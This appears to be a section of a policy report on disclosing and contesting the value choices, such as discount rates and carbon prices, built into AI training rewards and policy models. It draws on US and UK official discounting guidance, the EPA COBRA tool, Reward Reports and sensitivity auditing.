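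The first two rows give the 2% that the ministry asked for, since 0.5 + 1 × 1.5 = 2. At that rate, preventing the damage is worth $135,000 today and plan A passes. But the library's γ adds half a percentage point, which cuts the value to $82,000, so the plan fails. The ministry's economists might never have looked at γ, because it sounds like an engineering setting, but the table shows them that it changes the rate they asked for.

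The "unknown" entries are also useful. They keep readers from assuming that the developer tested everything, and critics can start with them.

The developer should also publish the undiscounted costs and benefits of the test plans for each year and region. Anyone could then apply their own discount rate or welfare weights without access to the simulator.

### Existing templates, and how much people use them

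Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning*, propose a six-part document that covers many of the same points. Developers explain where each measure in the reward came from and how they scaled the terms against each other. They also list the outcomes they monitor but leave out of the reward, and explain why. Other parts cover what happens after release: who has a stake in the system, whether those people can contest its decisions, which events would trigger a review, and what has changed since the last version. The template has no entry for decisions that would change under a different setting, although developers can use its evaluation section to compare behaviour under alternative designs.

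Sensitivity auditing is an older approach for any mathematical model that influences public policy. *What do I make of your Latinorum?* (Saltelli, Guimarães Pereira and colleagues, 2012) sets out its seven rules, which include watching for mathematics that impresses readers more than it informs them, "assumption hunting", and finding sensitive assumptions before critics do. Saltelli and colleagues would consider one-at-a-time tests like those in the table too weak on their own, because they miss the effects of changing several assumptions together.

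A Dutch public health institute had estimated that overhead power lines cause about half a case of childhood leukaemia a year. De Jong and colleagues identified 35 assumptions behind the figure, and a workshop that included experts from the institute ranked them by likely influence and rated how well evidence supported each one. The most influential assumptions were the worst supported. The most troublesome were already in numbers the institute had borrowed from other disciplines before it began its own calculations. A developer who imports a climate model with its welfare function already filled in can inherit assumptions in a similar way.

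A disclosure needs to include both the code that applies a value and the reason for choosing it. Integrated assessment modellers set a fairly good example. Because the code for DICE is public, other researchers, such as Nesje and colleagues, could rerun it with different discounting values. Published code doesn't explain why someone chose a number, though. The GATE appendix gives a reason for its 5% discount rate, but readers can tell only from the equations that the model applies the rate to utility.

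Gilbert and colleagues wrote example Reward Reports for four systems, including a traffic-control project and Meta's BlenderBot 3 chatbot, whose designers worked with them. None of the four systems scores public policies by their effect on welfare. In *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports*, Gilbert (2022) hoped that regulators, standards bodies and civil society groups would use the reports to hold designers to account. There seems to be no published case of anyone using a report to get a reward changed.

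Sensitivity auditing has a better record. *Sensitivity auditing* (Lo Piano, Sheikholeslami and colleagues, 2023) notes that the European Commission recommends the method, and applies it to the PISA school tests and to models of nutrition policy. An earlier paper, also titled *Sensitivity auditing* (2021), reviews six real-world applications. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) adapts the method to language models, with tests designed for where a model will be used and whom it will affect, such as job applicants in a hiring department. But in most of these cases, researchers audited other people's work, so there is evidence that the method finds problems but less evidence about whether anyone fixes them.

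### What AI law requires

The EU AI Act comes closest to requiring this kind of disclosure. Since August 2025, providers of new general-purpose models have had to keep technical documentation covering their key design choices, the reasons and assumptions behind them, and what the model is meant to optimise. A discount rate in a training reward arguably belongs there, but the Act never mentions one, and a provider could probably comply with a sentence about "economic welfare" that leaves out the rate.

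Providers have to show this documentation only to regulators who ask for it. The public gets a summary of the training data, which wouldn't reveal a reward formula. Most openly licensed models are exempt from the documentation duty unless they pose a systemic risk. A small network that sets tax rates isn't a general-purpose model, so the duty doesn't apply to it. The Act has similar documentation rules for "high-risk" systems, but its list of high-risk uses doesn't include setting income taxes, interest rates or carbon prices.

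California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, leave out even more. Both require the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. Neither requires a developer to publish a reward, list its value choices or answer people who disagree with them. A model that gave too little weight to the next century might do great harm without causing anything that counts as an incident under these laws.

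So an auditor who wants full disclosure will usually have to get it through a contract. A government buying a model can make the table a condition of purchase.

### Official discount rates as a precedent

Governments have long argued about these numbers in public, and the American case shows that this can work well but can also break down quickly.

Circular A-4 contains the US government's instructions for weighing the costs and benefits of regulations. The 2003 version has agencies use two discount rates, 3% based on consumption and 7% based on returns to investment. In April 2023, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) published a draft revision and invited comments. The final version, published that November with a document explaining OMB's response to the comments, lowered the rate to 2%. It also gave guidance on analysing who gains and loses, and on when to count effects abroad, according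 to the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *Office of Management and Budget (OMB) Revisions to Circular A-4*. It allowed agencies to give more weight to gains and losses for poorer people.

A single clause of the White House's executive order *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (2025) required OMB to revoke the revision and reinstate the 2003 version, which OMB did in February 2025. By then, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, the 2% rate had applied to proposed regulations for less than a year. In April, Vought's *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94* (2025) also replaced the 2023 edition of a companion circular on government programmes with the 1992 edition.

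A developer looking for the current official discount rate could easily pick the wrong one. OMB (2026) published new rates in March, but they are for comparing leases with purchases and for cost-effectiveness studies, and the covering memo excludes regulatory analysis.

The United Kingdom's discount rate has been steadier. Its Green Book, the Treasury's guide to assessing public projects, has used a version of the Ramsey rule since 2003. The standard rate of 3.5% combines 0.5% for pure time preference, 2% for the wealth effect (η = 1 and 2% growth) and 1% for the risk of catastrophe. It falls to 3% after 30 years and to 2.5% after 75.

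In December 2025 the government asked two economists to review the discount rate. For the *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, Freeman and Groom (2026) surveyed stakeholders, held panels with academic experts and presented their early conclusions to people who use the guidance. They recommend 3% for ordinary projects over the first 30 years. They recommend 1.5% for "social insurance" projects, such as pandemic preparedness, which pay off most when society is in trouble. The Treasury's current guidance, *Green Book supplementary guidance* (February 2026), still uses 3.5%. The IFoA, the actuaries' professional body, wrote in *Shaping the future under uncertainty* (2026) that it was still waiting for the Treasury's response at the start of August.

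| Official rate | Status | Value today of $1 million of damage in 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| US, 7% | In use since 2003 except under the 2023 revision | $1,200 |
| US, 3% | In use since 2003 except under the 2023 revision | $52,000 |
| US, 2% | Adopted 2023, withdrawn 2025 | $138,000 |
| UK, 3.5% falling to 2.5% | Current | $51,000 |
| UK, 3% falling to 2.25% | Proposed June 2026 for ordinary projects | $78,000 |
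| UK, 1.5% falling to 0.75% | Proposed June 2026 for social insurance | $339,000 |

(The US figures hold each rate constant for the whole century.) "We used an official rate" could therefore describe values that differ nearly 300-fold. The older American guidance gives two rates, 3% and 7%. An analyst can report results at both, but a developer training a model on a single reward has to choose one.

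The review also shows why a disclosure should list the parts of a rate. The new 3% includes 1% for risk, just as the old 3.5% did. But the old 1% covered the risk of a catastrophe, whereas the new 1% reflects that most projects bring the largest benefits when the economy is already doing well. Freeman and Groom would also abolish the separate 1.5% rate currently used for health. They point out that analysts can get almost the same result by discounting health at the existing 3.5% while assuming that its value grows by 2% a year. An auditor who compared only the discount rates would think the two methods disagreed.

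Freeman and Groom make the surprising recommendation that analysts stop testing other discount rates. At present, analysts of very long-term projects also report results with pure time preference set to zero. Freeman and Groom argue that the official rate should express the Treasury's single best view of social welfare, and that projects affecting later generations should publish their undiscounted costs and benefits so that people can debate fairness separately. The proposal has some merit, because officials who can choose among several rates can choose one that makes their project pass. The undiscounted figures are also more useful to critics than one extra test, because critics can apply any rate to them.

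The ban should not extend to AI training, though. A minister can look at the undiscounted figures and overrule the official calculation, but a model in training receives only the reward. The developer therefore needs to know in advance which decisions depend on the discount rate, and can only find out by testing other rates.

### Putting no price on carbon

The social cost of carbon has fared worse than the discount rate. US agencies had used estimates of it since 2008 (Congressional Research Service, *Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases*, 2025), and the figure under the Biden administration was $190 per ton (Chemnick, *White House bars agencies from using social cost of carbon*, 2025). An executive order in January 2025 disbanded the group that maintained the official estimates. In May, Clark told agencies that they would need to price emissions in "few to none" of their decisions (*Guidance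 Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154*, 2025). Under the guidance, even agencies that have to measure emissions should generally not price them, and they should consider only effects within the United States unless a law requires otherwise.

Clark mainly argues that a dollar figure would mislead the public because the uncertainties are too great. The memo lists real uncertainties about future growth, technology and discount rates. It also lists doubt about whether greenhouse gases are changing the climate, but the evidence doesn't support that doubt. Saltelli and colleagues make a related complaint from a very different starting point. They criticise both Stern and his opponents for taking highly uncertain numbers, such as discount rates, at face value in calculations that cover two centuries.

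Uncertainty about the size of a harm isn't a reason to count it as zero. Lo Piano and colleagues warn that people can exaggerate uncertainty to defeat a regulator's assessment, just as they can hide it to make a forecast look precise. In a written analysis, officials can at least read about a harm that has no price. But if a developer applied the memo to a climate simulator by deleting the damage term, a model trained on that simulator would learn to treat every emissions cut as a pure cost.

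### When an official rate is withdrawn

The closest documented case of a model still using a withdrawn discount rate involves ordinary software. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has a tool called COBRA that estimates the health benefits of cleaner air, some of which arrive over 20 years. In May 2025, three months after OMB withdrew the 2023 circular, EPA's *COBRA Questions and Answers* still described a default discount rate of 2% "based on OMB Circular A-4".

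On 30 September, EPA changed its COBRA web page to tell staff to use discount rates of 3% and 7%, and removed the link to the 2023 guidance. It didn't change the software, so staff had to enter the new rates by hand. EDGI, a group that monitors federal websites, found the change by comparing saved copies of the page and reported it in *Changes to EPA's COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy*.

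Iowa State University's *What are the implications of changing the discount rate*, written in response to the COBRA change, gives the example of a policy that costs $5 million now and brings $10 million of health benefits in 20 years. Those benefits are worth $6.7 million today at the old rate of 2%, and $5.5 million or $2.6 million at the new rates of 3% and 7%. The policy therefore passes a cost-benefit test at 2% and 3% but fails at 7%. The break-even rate is about 3.5%.

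COBRA's users could at least enter a different rate, but users of a model trained at 2% can't change the rate used in its training. If a developer had trained an adviser in 2024 and rewarded it for approving policies like this one, it would have gone on recommending them after OMB withdrew the rate, because its weights would not have changed. Putting the new rate in a language model's prompt might work when the model calculates explicitly, but its advice could still reflect the old rate when no calculation is involved. Nobody seems to have tested this.

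If the official discount rate rises from 2% to 7%, the right decision changes from approval to rejection only for policies whose break-even rate lies between the two, so an auditor can build a test set from those. If the model still approves most of them, it needs retraining. A developer who expects the rate to change can avoid retraining with a model whose discount rate is adjustable, provided its training covered the new rate.

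Whether the developer should switch depends on why they chose 2%. If they chose it because it was official, that reason no longer holds. If they chose it because it was the median recommendation in the survey by Drupp and colleagues, the withdrawal gives them no new evidence about discounting, although a government customer might still insist on the change. The code would contain the same number in either case, so readers need the "source" column of the disclosure to see which reason applies.

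### Who should choose

Experts usually choose the values by default, because they write the models. They know what the parameters do, and they are less likely than most people to confuse a discount on money with a discount on wellbeing. But they have much less authority to decide what the values should be. Manski quotes Paul Samuelson's view that economists should work out the consequences of value judgements whether or not they share them, which leaves society to supply the judgements. Manski writes that in practice economists have had to guess at a welfare function, and he worries that the functions they commonly study are far from what people want.

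Elected governments have a better claim to decide on public spending, because voters can remove them. They can also run an open process, as OMB did in 2023. But one clause of an executive order undid the result, and EDGI found that nearly ten months later the government still hadn't sought peer review or public comment on the reversal. A training reward based on each government's choices would have changed twice in about 15 months.

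Governments also answer only to people who can vote for them, which leaves out people in other countries and people who will be born in 2100. The Clark memo explicitly leaves out other countries by limiting the analysis to domestic effects. If a ton of carbon dioxide does $190 of damage and a tenth of that falls inside the United States, counting only domestic harm reduces the price to $19.

A third possibility is to ask the people a decision will affect. In *Value judgments in a COVID-19 vaccination model* (2021), Stephanie Harvard and colleagues examined the choices behind one such model and argued that modellers should explain them in terms non-experts can follow and invite the public to help make them. The order in which EpiWorld's rules hand out vaccines would be a good choice to open to the public in this way. The paper is a case study of the judgements in a model, so it is better evidence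 that public involvement is needed than of how well it works.

Saltelli and colleagues suggest citizens' juries, focus groups or interviews that reveal the model in layers, so that people can see as much detail as they want. They also report that when Laes and colleagues showed stakeholders the roughly 30 steps and assumptions behind an estimate of the cost of a large nuclear accident, many rejected the model as a policy tool because they found its assumptions implausible or contentious. Disclosure let these stakeholders challenge the model effectively, but a rejection like theirs also leaves a developer without a number to train on.

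Public involvement has other problems. The organisers decide who counts as affected, and foreigners and future generations are still hard to include. A jury that asks for fairness must also decide what should be equal. Manski gives the example of a treatment that works better for some groups than for others. Treating every group at the same rate would leave their health unequal, so the jury would have to choose between equal treatment rates and equal health.

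Finally, the developer could let the user choose. That seems right when someone asks about their own pension, since they will live with the result. It is much harder to justify when a minister sets the discount rate for climate damage that will mostly fall on other people. Letting users choose also makes it easy for them to get the answer they wanted.

No single group can make these value choices well. For public decisions, it is probably best for an elected government to set the defaults after taking expert advice and public comments, and for users to be free to change the settings that affect only themselves. The developer would report effects on foreigners and later generations separately. These groups would still have no vote, but people would be more likely to notice if they were left out.

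### Giving a challenge some force

Disclosure on its own achieves little. EDGI spotted the change to COBRA and could publish a blog post about it, but had no way to make the agency respond. The Reward Reports template helps a little. One of its suggested triggers for a review is a demand for an audit from a group that already has the power to make one, and the questions in the BlenderBot 3 report include who can veto the system's public operation. But filling in the form doesn't give anyone either power, and "nobody" is a valid answer to the veto question.

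Opening a reward to challenge can also give opponents a way to obstruct. Saltelli and colleagues recall that critics of a US proposal on risk assessment in 2006 saw it as an attempt to slow regulation in the name of transparency. A company that dislikes a carbon price could stall a climate model in the same way by disputing every parameter in turn. One way to limit this is to require each challenger to propose a different setting, give a reason for it, and identify a decision it would change. The developer would then have to reply in public within a fixed time. In the invented example, a challenge to γ would qualify, but a challenge to when the run ends wouldn't, because extending it to 300 years changed neither plan.

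The developer also has to be able to act on a good objection, which can require another training run. Before signing the contract, a ministry should settle who pays for that run and how soon the developer must deliver the retrained model.
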